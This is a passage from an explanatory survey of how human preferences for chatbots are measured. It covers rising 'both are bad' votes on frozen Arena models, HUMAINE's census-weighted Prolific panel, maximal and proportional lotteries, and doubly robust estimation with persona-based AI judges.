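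To protect privacy and make voting easy, the site requires no account and collects no demographic information, so nobody can check the voters' ages or occupations, or weight the votes to match the French population. A recruited panel can collect those details but usually gathers far fewer votes. The mix of voters may also change quickly, since a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. If students prefer different answers, the ranking could change even if every model stays the same. Termignon and colleagues describe the ranking as indicative.

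### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Even a stable group of voters can change its standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested for this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* by analysing 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of "frozen" models (dated versions that vendors describe as fixed, and open models whose weights don't change). They excluded names such as "gemini-pro" that can later point to a newer model. This left 106 models in 2,231 different pairs.

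An Arena vote combines two kinds of judgment. Choosing the better answer is comparative, while "both are bad" is absolute because it depends on a minimum standard. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r the lowest quality that the voter accepts. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q_A, q_B) < r.

Rejections can become more common for a fixed pair of models because voters raise r, voters notice more flaws, or the answers get worse. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in either of the first two cases, which can't be distinguished from each other using the votes alone.

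The regression gives each pair of models its own baseline and estimates the average monthly change from it. For example, it compares results for GPT-4 against Claude 2 in one month with results for the same pair in another, so the arrival of better models can't directly affect the estimates. The table gives the changes in percentage points per month, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
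|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
| Stronger model wins, as a share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers and left ties unchanged. A simpler comparison shows the same rise. The share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% between May to October 2023 and February to August 2024 across the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in each period, and it rose in every pair.

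The site's raw figures don't show voters' standards rising, because the models' answers improved by roughly enough to offset it. Across all models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023.

The votes were not independent either. Accounting for events that affected all votes in the same week raised the standard error of the main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18, but the effect is still large compared with that error.

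### Prompts, models and the website

Visitors might have asked harder questions over time, vendors might have changed how they ran the models, or the website might have encouraged rejections. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by adding controls or restricting the data.

| Possible explanation | Test | Change in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Control for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags | +1.63 |
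| Harder prompts | Use only easy English prompts without follow-up turns | +1.30 |
| Changes in how vendors run models | Use only models whose answers kept a stable length | +1.16 |
| Changes to the voting page | Give each period between 56 page changes its own baseline | +1.03 |
| A few very active voters | Drop the 1% who cast 22% of the votes | +1.65 |

All of these estimates are clearly above zero. The trend was positive in all 28 specifications and statistically significant in all but one, which used the small number of prompts that recur very often. Stable answer length is only indirect evidence that a vendor changed nothing, but the trend also appeared for open models, at +2.12 points a month.

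Prompts are the hardest explanation to rule out because the public log doesn't contain their text. An AI model tagged the difficulty of every prompt using the same criteria, but the tags may miss some kinds of difficulty. Chen and colleagues estimated that, under the method's standard assumption, such unrecorded features would need to be 36 times as influential as the recorded ones to remove the trend. Equally influential features would remove it only if a complete description of the prompts could explain 23% of the variation in votes within pairs, about twelve times what the recorded features explain.

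### Returning voters and new ones

Verdicts could also become harsher because different people are voting. To follow individual voters, Chen and colleagues used identifiers that the site derives from IP addresses and scrambles before publication. Among 24,508 identifiers with votes at least a month apart, "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.90 points a month. For votes from the same identifier on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month (standard error 0.68).

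Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first vote. Chen and colleagues compared each identifier's first recorded vote and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. This fits the idea that people had become used to better AI before they reached the site. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, so the rise was not an immediate reaction to a good answer.

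A family or university can share one network address, though, and one person can use several. If a stricter visitor takes over an old address, the data will look as if one person had become stricter. A voter who appears to be new may also be a returning one with a new address. The evidence that verdicts on unchanged models became harsher is therefore stronger than the evidence that particular people changed their standards. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by showing people stronger or weaker AI and then asking them to rate the same saved answers.

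### Correcting the drift with frozen models

If standards rise for all models together, votes on some models can show how much to correct the results for others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that didn't include it. They then subtracted those changes from the results for the model's own pairs.

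Suppose rejections on one model's pairs rise from 15% to 24% between March and July, while rejections on the other frozen pairs rise by 8 points. The correction subtracts those 8 points and leaves a rise of 1 point, which might reflect a real change in how the vendor runs the model. Without the correction, the model would appear to have become much worse.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models rose significantly, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. Three models still rose significantly and one fell significantly, so the method removed most of the shared drift but not every difference between models. The method works only if the reference models receive votes in the same period and from a similar group of people. The frozen models also received new prompts each month, and Chen and colleagues note that repeating fixed prompts with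 fixed answers would be a stricter reference.

### Comparative and absolute labels

Comparative labels were more stable over time than absolute labels. In 2024, the 95% interval for the total change in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. But during 2023, when there were few votes, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level before partly recovering. Opposite changes in individual pairs can also cancel out in the overall share.

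Some ratings can change even when voters' preferences between answers stay the same. Some Bradley-Terry calculations, including the one that Chen and colleagues used, count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, but the decisive share falls from 64% to 50% as voters choose "both are bad" more often. The stronger model's average score falls from 0.607 to 0.583, and its lead shrinks from about 75 Elo points to 58, although neither model has changed.

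Absolute labels such as "good" and "bad" should be dated because people's standards change. If an evaluator calibrates an AI judge on labels from 2023, the Rogan-Gladen correction can at best estimate the share of answers that people would have accepted in 2023. Training data that mixes acceptability labels from different years has the same problem.

A higher standard isn't necessarily an error, because people may need more from AI than they did before. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting satisfaction by current standards alongside a measure tied to frozen references. They also suggest asking voters separately, for every comparison, which answer is better and whether the answers are acceptable.

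## HUMAINE: a stratified sample weighted to the census

HUMAINE is a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Prolific recruits people from chosen demographic groups and, unlike Arena and compar:IA, can weight the results by each group's share of the national population. This corrects for having too many young people, for example, but only if the young people on the panel resemble those who never joined it. Even a perfectly weighted average can favour a model that a minority dislikes.

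### Who took part and what they compared

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report on 23,404 participants in the US and UK who compared 28 models. They recruited from 22 strata, or population groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. The strata overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, which gives small groups far more votes than a proportional sample would.

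Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Participants then compared the models on four dimensions (task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity of interaction; and trust, ethics and safety) and picked an overall winner, with ties allowed throughout. The four dimensions came from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 scales, many of which turned out to measure much the same thing.

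### A shared skill with group adjustments

Like Arena, HUMAINE uses a form of the Bradley-Terry model, with additional terms for ties and demographic groups. On each dimension, model i has a baseline skill θᵢ and a small adjustment for every group. For a given participant, Δuᵢ is the sum of model i's adjustments for that person's age, ethnic and political groups. The advantage of model i over model j is

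η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ)/√3,

and the three possible outcomes have probabilities

Pr[ i wins ] = e^η / Z, Pr[ tie ] = ν / Z, Pr[ j wins ] = e^(−η) / Z,

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. The parameter ν controls how common ties are. When two models are evenly matched, ν = 0.22 gives about 10% ties and ν = 3.7 gives 65%. With ν = 0.22, an advantage of 0.2 means that model i wins 54% of the time, ties 10% and loses 36%.

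The model is hierarchical, so it estimates all the adjustments on one axis, such as age, together. If age groups vote alike, it shrinks their adjustments towards zero. It is set up to favour small group differences, so only clear evidence produces a large estimate. This prevents chance results in a small group from looking like real preferences, but it can also understate real differences.

### Post-stratification

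Post-stratification weights each group's results by its share of the target population. For example, if a study collects equal numbers of votes from three age groups that prefer model A to model B at different rates, the overall preference rate is the average of the three groups' rates, weighted by their population shares.

| Age group | Share preferring A | Share of sample | Share of census |
|---|---|---|---|
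| 18–34 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 28% |
| 35–54 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 55 and over | 0.42 | 1/3 | 39% |

The unweighted average is (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.42)/3 = 0.507, so A wins. The weighted average is

0.28 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.50 + 0.39 × 0.42 = 0.497,

so B wins. Nobody's vote has changed, but the oldest group now counts for more.

With 1,000 independent votes per age group, the 95% interval around 0.497 runs from 0.479 to 0.515, which includes a tie at 0.5, so the reversal could be sampling error. Establishing B's lead would take about 31,000 votes per group.

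Weighting adds little uncertainty in this example because the census shares are close to a third each. It adds more when group sizes differ greatly. If a study collects 4,000 votes, split equally among four groups, but one group makes up 80% of the population and the other three share the rest equally, the weighted votes are only as informative as about 1,530 from a simple random sample.

HUMAINE applies population weights to the group adjustments in its statistical model, not to the votes. For each AI model, it multiplies every group's adjustment by that group's share of the population and adds the results to the AI model's baseline skill. It then computes the AI model's expected points against each of the 27 others, counting a win as one point and a tie as half. Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about political affiliation, so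 the political weights must come from another source.

Averaging skills can give a different winner from averaging votes. Suppose 40% of people belong to a group where A's advantage is 1.0, the other 60% to a group where it is −0.6, and there are no ties. A's average advantage is 0.04, from which we would predict that A wins 52% of votes. But A would win 88% of votes in the first group and 23% in the second, or 49% overall. The two calculations nearly agree when group differences are small, as they seem to be in HUMAINE.

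### How much groups disagree

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as participants' age increased, and it ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

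Some of this movement is chance, especially among nearly tied models. Comparing it with the shifts between randomly formed groups of the same size would show how much. The age effect is probably not just noise, because it is about twice as large as the others even though all the strata have similar numbers of comparisons. The order of the two smaller effects is less certain. Prolific's launch post, *HUMAINE*, used slightly less data and reported more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political ones. It also concluded that demographic gaps did not fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

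The tie rate was 10% for overall winner but 65% for trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to judge safety. The most common conversation topics were health, sport and technology. The tie rate for overall winner rose from 9.7% in the youngest age group to 12.5% in the oldest.

Prolific's later report, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers data up to June 2026 and seems to contradict the findings about age. Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, such as whether they prefer one model on every dimension or trade one quality against another. It explains that demographics predict little about an individual but can still move a group's average enough to change the ranks of closely matched models. The age example above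 makes this plausible, since the youngest and oldest groups differ by 18 percentage points even though age explains only 2.2% of the variance in individual votes.

### How representative the sample is

Weighting corrects only for the traits used to set the weights. Within each group, it assumes that panel members have the same preferences as everyone else. Suppose half of the people aged 55 and over would never join an online panel, and 55% of that half prefer A, compared with 42% of the half who would join. The group's true rate is then 48.5%, which makes the national average 52.2%, so A wins after all. Adjusting the age weights would not reveal the error.

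Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena for relying on self-selected voters. Recruiting by group prevents one enthusiastic group from dominating the results, but Prolific's participants also selected themselves when they joined the panel. They are comfortable enough online to do paid studies, which may affect what they want from a chatbot. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply outside the US and UK, and that gender, education and socioeconomic status could reveal further differences. Sampling by those traits too would help, but if demographics explain as little as Prolific reports, a sample could match the census on all of them and still have an unusual mix of tastes.

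The weights also adjust only for who took part, not for what they asked. Participants chose a topic for a paid task lasting about 15 minutes, and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, while only 2.4% were about technical assistance. A company whose customers mainly write code would learn little from the overall ranking, even if the participants were a perfect sample of adults.

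**Combined groups.** The statistical model adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes, for example, that being older has the same effect on Labour and Conservative voters. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. Depending on the country and the pair of traits, between 7% and 50% of the variation between combined groups did not fit the additive pattern. The largest deviation was 2.0 percentage points in the US and 8.5 in the UK, where some combined groups were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK made only 26 comparisons, and a 10% tie rate estimated from 26 comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points. The researchers kept the simpler model because nearly half of the groups defined by all three traits had fewer than 100 comparisons. Tie rates measure how often people choose a tie, not which AI model they prefer, so the check tests the ranking's assumption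 only indirectly.

People could take part once for each stratum they belonged to, and again in later rounds of data collection. Petrova and colleagues say that their hierarchical model accounts for this repeat participation. The model does separate the effects of a person's groups, but it has no term for the individual participant. It therefore treats two votes from the same person as independent after adjusting for their groups, which can make the intervals too narrow.

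Prolific later found that the 9,681 people who had made at least two comparisons tended to repeat their style of judging. Their past judgments helped predict whether they would call a tie, but hardly helped predict which model they would choose. The missing term may therefore matter more for tie rates than for the ranking.

It is also unclear how many different people took part. The paper's 119,890 judgments on five dimensions come from about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one for each of the 23,404 "participants", which is surprising if many people returned. An earlier abstract of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* gave 21,352 participants, but the launch post gives the same number for completed feedback forms. The participant count may therefore include some people more than once.

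HUMAINE chose pairs of models adaptively, using a version of TrueSkill, a rating system designed for matching video-game players. It favoured pairs whose result was hard to predict. If the statistical model is correct, this doesn't bias the skill estimates, because each choice depends only on earlier votes that are already in the data. But if preferences are circular, the estimates depend on which pairs were compared. HUMAINE ran a separate tournament in each stratum, so part of an apparent difference between groups could come from which pairs each group saw.

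All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that recruited panels are better than volunteers. Prolific says in its *Product Updates* that it now applies its HUMAINE expertise to customers' evaluation projects. That interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the company has released the votes for others to analyse. But a comparison with a probability sample, in which researchers select people at random from the whole population, would best support its case.

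### Maximal lotteries and minority groups

Even if the weights are right and every group is well represented, the average can hide a minority's preferences. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a company that uses the average to choose one model will choose A, and the 40% will get the model they like less.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative to a single ranking: a lottery that assigns each model a probability of being used. A maximal lottery wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, counting ties as half. It exists even when preferences are circular, and if one model beats every other, the lottery always picks that model.

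This guarantee applies to the pooled population, not to each group within it. In one of the paper's examples, the users are English and Spanish speakers choosing among three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, also by 80% to 20%. If 51% of users speak English, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall and gets all the probability, although 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. If 49% speak English, models 1 and 3 each get 49.5% of the probability. A two-point error in the population weights can therefore move about half the probability from one model to another.

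Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible population weights. In its strictest form, it protects every group, however small. In the example, it uses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third, and wins at least 40% of comparisons against any model in both groups. Always using model 1 guarantees a win rate of 50% among English speakers but only 20% among Spanish speakers.

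The researchers tested the method on HUMAINE votes for 15 models, grouping people by ethnicity and then by political affiliation. They computed the lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. Allowing for larger changes in the weights raised the lowest win rates among the ethnic groups and modestly lowered the highest. They did not test age groups, where HUMAINE found the most disagreement.

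Protecting the worst-off group requires good data on that group. The smallest ethnic group in this test had 1,392 votes, about 13 for each of the 105 pairs of models, so some apparent disagreements are probably noise. The held-out votes are a useful check on this. The paper also gives a rule for choosing the range of weights from the data, but the rule assumes that group membership is an i.i.d. sample from the population. HUMAINE set the group sizes in advance, so they can't be used to estimate the groups' true shares.

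### Proportional and groupwise methods

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each group influence in proportion to its size. It defines groups by people's first choices, so its method needs no demographic labels. The method aims for a system that gives each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise votes set only an upper limit on how many people rank an answer first. If 30% of people prefer B to A, at most 30% can have B as their first choice.

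The method finds the lowest vote share that each answer receives against any other, then scales these shares to add up to 100%. Suppose 50% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A. The lowest shares are 50% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C, which add up to 120%. After scaling, the system gives A and B 41.7% of the time each and C 16.7%. The true first-choice shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, so every answer gets at least 83% of its fair share. This minimum is 1 divided by the total of the lowest shares (1/1.2), and the same calculation gives a guarantee for any set of pairwise votes.

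This protects minority answers but lowers average satisfaction. When people are split 60% to 40% between two answers, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60% of them. Giving each answer in proportion to its support satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average, because the answers aren't matched to the people who prefer them. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF chose films that beat a random film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. But RLHF left some first choices with no chance of selection, while the proportional method gave each film at least 49% of its fair share on average. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose the majority winner and also guarantee every first choice some share. Their method has a setting that adjusts the balance between these two goals.

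A system that knows which groups a user belongs to can avoid some of this conflict by giving different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for groups that are named in advance and may overlap, as HUMAINE's do. It guarantees that, within every group, no fixed lottery beats the system by more than a small margin on average. The margin shrinks as the group contributes more votes and grows only slightly as more groups are added.

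Brodkey and colleagues also limit the loss in each group's average satisfaction, under a further assumption about how people's choices reflect their satisfaction. Some loss is unavoidable in the worst case because pairwise votes record which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. The loss can be close to zero if a group's members share a favourite answer.

The experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and six overlapping groups. For the worst-off group, the best fixed lottery was on average 1.08 times as satisfying as the groupwise method, 1.12 times as satisfying as choosing coffees uniformly at random, and 1.28 times as satisfying as a single maximal lottery learned for everyone. The single lottery therefore left the worst-off group with a poorer result than random choice. The formal guarantee is weak at this sample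 size because, for a group containing a fifth of the respondents, it permits a margin larger than any that could occur. The evidence for the method here therefore comes from the experiment.

The theorem also assumes that voters are drawn independently from the population that will use the system. If the voters come from a paid panel, the guarantee for people aged 55 and over would apply to the kind of people that age who join panels.

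## Estimating the ratings of people missing from the sample

The post-stratification that HUMAINE uses still leaves a noisy estimate for any group with few raters. Researchers can get extra ratings cheaply by giving an AI judge a persona, which is a description of a person such as a woman over 60 with a high-school education, and asking for the rating that person would give. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines persona ratings with human ratings from an unrepresentative mix of people or items. Personas sometimes make large errors about real groups, and the method can correct these errors only for groups that have supplied some human ratings.

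### Covariate shift and selection bias

The evaluator has human ratings from one population, the source, but wants the average rating in another, the target. Covariate shift, which earlier meant a change in the mix of texts, here also includes a change in the mix of raters. For example, crowdworkers may be younger and more educated than the users of a healthcare chatbot. Selection bias occurs when the chance of completing a rating depends on the rater or the item, as when people skip disturbing conversations.

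Let w stand for everything recorded about a rater and an item. In the experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, w consists of the rater's gender, race, age and education, plus 15 numbers that summarise the text. Let Y be the rating the rater would give the item. The estimand θ is the average of Y in the target population.

### The doubly robust estimator

The method trains two models. The first, μ̂(w), predicts the human rating. It learns from the completed human ratings and uses the persona's rating as one of its inputs. The second, α̂(w), gives each completed rating a weight, whose correct value is

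α(w) = [ probability of w in the target / probability of w in the source ] / probability of completing the rating.

Uncompleted ratings get a weight of 0. The estimate is

θ̂ = average of μ̂ over the target + average of α̂ × (Y − μ̂) over the source.

The first term is the average predicted rating. The second term corrects that average using the residuals (the differences between human ratings and predictions), weighted so that the sample resembles the target population.

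For example, suppose group A gives a chatbot an average rating of 0.8 and group B gives it 0.4. The target population is half A and half B, so θ is 0.60, but the sample is 90% A, so its average is 0.76. Personas predict 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. For simplicity, the table uses these predictions directly as μ̂, so the average residual is +0.1 in A and −0.2 in B. The correct weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B.

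| Predictions for A and B | Weights for A and B | Calculation | Estimate (truth: 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas: 0.7, 0.6 | No correction | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Personas: 0.7, 0.6 | Correct: 0.556, 5 | 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Correct: 0.8, 0.4 | Any | 0.60 + 0 | 0.60 |
| Personas: 0.7, 0.6 | Equal: 1, 1 | 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.72 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are correct. The last row is the result from prediction-powered inference, which weights every human rating equally. Its correction moves the estimate further from the truth here because most of the residuals come from group A.

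When both models are wrong, the bias is the average over the source of

(α̂ − α) × (μ − μ̂),

where μ is the true average rating for a given w. Because the two errors multiply, halving both of them divides the bias by four. In the example, it would fall from 0.12 to 0.03.

Dropout changes the weights. If half of group B's raters quit before finishing, each remaining rating from B needs a weight of 10. The usual approach trains one model for the ratio of probabilities and another for completion, then divides the first by the second. But a small error in a low completion probability can produce a huge error in the weight. Guerdan and colleagues instead learn the weight β(w) for completed ratings directly, by minimising a "Riesz loss":

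average of C × β(w)² over the source − 2 × average of β(w) over the target,

where C is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. Without dropout, group B contributes 0.1β² − 2 × 0.5β to this loss, which is lowest at β = 5, the correct weight.

### When the confidence interval is valid

The paper's main theorem is that the usual 95% interval around θ̂ reaches 95% coverage as both samples grow, provided the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of target examples. With 10,000 examples, 1/√N is 0.01, so as a rough guide both errors must be below 0.1. A method that relied on one model alone would need an error below 0.01. The procedure splits the source data into folds and applies each model only to ratings it wasn't trained on.

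Guerdan and colleagues describe the interval as valid when either model is "of sufficient quality", but their theorem requires the errors of both models to shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. It therefore doesn't cover a weighting model that stays wrong however much data it gets, even if the predictions become accurate very fast.

The theorem also assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, ratings of an item have the same mean and spread in the source and the target. Every kind of rater and item in the target must also occur in the source, with some chance of a completed rating. Among raters and items with the same w, whether a rating is completed must be unrelated to its value. The samples must also be independent, which is doubtful when one person rates many items. *Handling Missing Responses Under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*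 (Zeng et al.) extends the theory of doubly robust estimation to correlated ratings.

Better personas can help the prediction model learn from limited data, but they don't replace human raters. In large samples, the theorem's formula for the variance doesn't depend on persona quality. With 1,000 yes-or-no ratings in the example, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, the 95% interval is ±5 percentage points even with perfect predictions of both group averages and unlimited target examples. Group B's 100 ratings account for 93% of the variance, so recruiting more people from group B is the best way to narrow the interval.

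### Tests on simulated panels

Nobody knows the true average for a real target population, so Guerdan and colleagues built a simulation framework in which they know it. They can also vary the covariate shift, the dropout rate and the quality of the personas.

The framework has three datasets. The first is fully synthetic. The second uses 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a dataset of people's chats with language models, but GPT-5 replaced the human raters and scored helpfulness from 1 to 100. The third uses conversations from DICES, a safety dataset, with real human ratings from 1 to 4. Its source conversations each contained one type of harm, while its target conversations contained several. The mix of raters also shifted from the DICES panel, where 65% had a college degree, towards US census figures, where 38% do.

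They created most persona ratings by adding noise and bias to the human ratings:

persona rating = ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ²) × noise + η × length of the scale.

The parameter ρ sets the correlation with the human rating, and η sets the bias. The table shows results averaged over all settings, with 40 trials in each. The target coverage for the intervals was 95%.

| Method | Coverage: synthetic | Coverage: PRISM | Coverage: DICES | Average error: DICES | Interval width: DICES |
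|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reweighted human ratings | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Predictions without correction | 44% | 2% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| RePPI (recalibrated prediction-powered inference) | 56% | 66% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, two weight models | 85% | 82% | 32% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
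| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The doubly robust method with the Riesz loss did best on all three datasets, but its coverage fell below 95% on DICES, the only one with human ratings. Its DICES intervals were nearly twice as wide as RePPI's, which explains part of its higher coverage. But its average error was half as large as RePPI's, so the wider intervals don't explain all of the improvement.

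The poor result for personas alone is weak evidence about real personas, because the bias built into the simulation is nearly as large as the error. With η at 0.1, the bias is 9.9 points on PRISM's scale and 0.3 on DICES's, while the average errors are 10.0 and 0.34. The simulated personas also have an unrealistic advantage. The formula starts from each person's own rating, so they reflect some of that person's individual taste, whereas a real persona prompt contains only the recorded traits and the text.

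Guerdan and colleagues therefore also tried real persona ratings from four language models on DICES. The correlation between these ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. The doubly robust method had clearly higher coverage than RePPI with all four models.

A simulation like this can show whether a method recovers a known answer when the evaluator has recorded the traits that matter, but not whether the evaluator of a real panel has recorded them. In the DICES test, the "target population" is the same panel with different weights, so nobody outside the panel supplied a rating. Changes in the conversations contributed more to the covariate shift than changes in the raters, so this is mainly a test of new items. The researchers also chose a smaller weighting model partly because it improved coverage, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true average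 couldn't choose a model in the same way.

### Groups with no ratings and traits nobody recorded

If the sample contains nobody from group B, B's correct weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. The estimator can still correct the persona's prediction for A from 0.7 to 0.8, but it has no residuals for B, so that prediction stays at 0.6. The estimate is then 0.70, whether B's true average is 0.4 or 0.9. The hospital that has only developers' votes has the same problem. It could generate thousands of ratings from patient personas and might get a narrow interval, but nothing in its data would reveal an error in the predictions for patients.

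Even a small sample from the missing group would help. As in the earlier check with 100 patients' labels, 100 ratings from B would be enough to detect that the persona's prediction is 0.2 too high.

Like post-stratification, the method can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded, and this problem is harder to notice. Suppose half of group B uses chatbots often and gives an average rating of 0.55, while the other half rarely uses them and gives 0.25. If only frequent users join the panel and nobody records chatbot use, B's average appears to be 0.55. The method then converges on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.675 instead of the true 0.60. The weights are correct for every recorded trait, and the error doesn't show up in the residuals.

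Evaluators can avoid estimating some of the weights by choosing at random which ratings to collect. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a doubly robust method of this kind, in which an AI judge rates every item and people rate a subsample. The evaluator sets each item's chance of human review, so those probabilities don't need to be estimated. Random selection doesn't solve the problem of people who refuse to take part, because the evaluator doesn't control their chance of responding.

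### How well personas match real groups

The case for personas is strongest when the model has detailed information about a person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study that built AI agents from interviews with individuals and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The agents predicted participants' answers 83% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For agents given only demographic traits, the figure was 74%. People missing from a sample usually haven't given an interview, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

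Predicting a group's average differs from predicting one person's answer. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that language models can estimate a group's average opinion better than human annotators can, even annotators who belong to the group. One reason is that the models' estimates vary less. This advantage disappears if a model has a large, consistent bias about the group.

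*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found such biases when it compared the distributions of ratings from 23 open-weight models with those from real groups of annotators. Without a persona, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best. Adding a persona improved the match for every group in models that had only basic pretraining. In instruction-tuned models, which evaluators normally use as judges, it had almost no effect on average but made the match worse for some groups.

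The largest losses were in ratings of offensive comments. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to shifting about 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction on a five-point scale. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompts evoke stereotypes of the groups.

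Results also depend heavily on the task. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026), GPT-5.2 estimated the average ratings of three age groups. With personas, its intervals contained the true average 93.3% of the time for politeness but only 13.3% for offensiveness. Without personas, the figure for offensiveness was 11.7%, so most of the error came from how the model rates offensiveness in general. Correcting the estimates with 200 human ratings raised coverage to 95%.

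Mehrotra and colleagues also tested a method that collects more of the human ratings from groups where the model makes larger errors. For people aged 50 and over, this reduced the average error on offensiveness from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but it raised the average error across all three groups from 3.9 to 6.0. The method therefore suits an evaluator who cares most about the group whose ratings are hardest to estimate.

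Both studies of group ratings took their politeness and offensiveness data from POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings from annotators recruited through Prolific, so they aren't fully independent evidence. They also concern short texts, not choices between chatbot answers. Still, they give good reason not to use persona ratings without human ones. A persona that consistently exaggerates a difference can be useful in a doubly robust estimate, because the prediction model can learn to shrink the difference if it has human ratings from the group.

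Personas' answers can also have the right average but the wrong spread. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated answers about trust in health care clustered more tightly around the middle than real people's answers. An evaluator who used them to measure disagreement would underestimate it.

### Judges trained on a population's preferences

Another approach trains a judge to predict how a whole population divides, without imitating individual people. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues, a team led from Google, define the target p* as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer B to answer A. The judge reports a probability p and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

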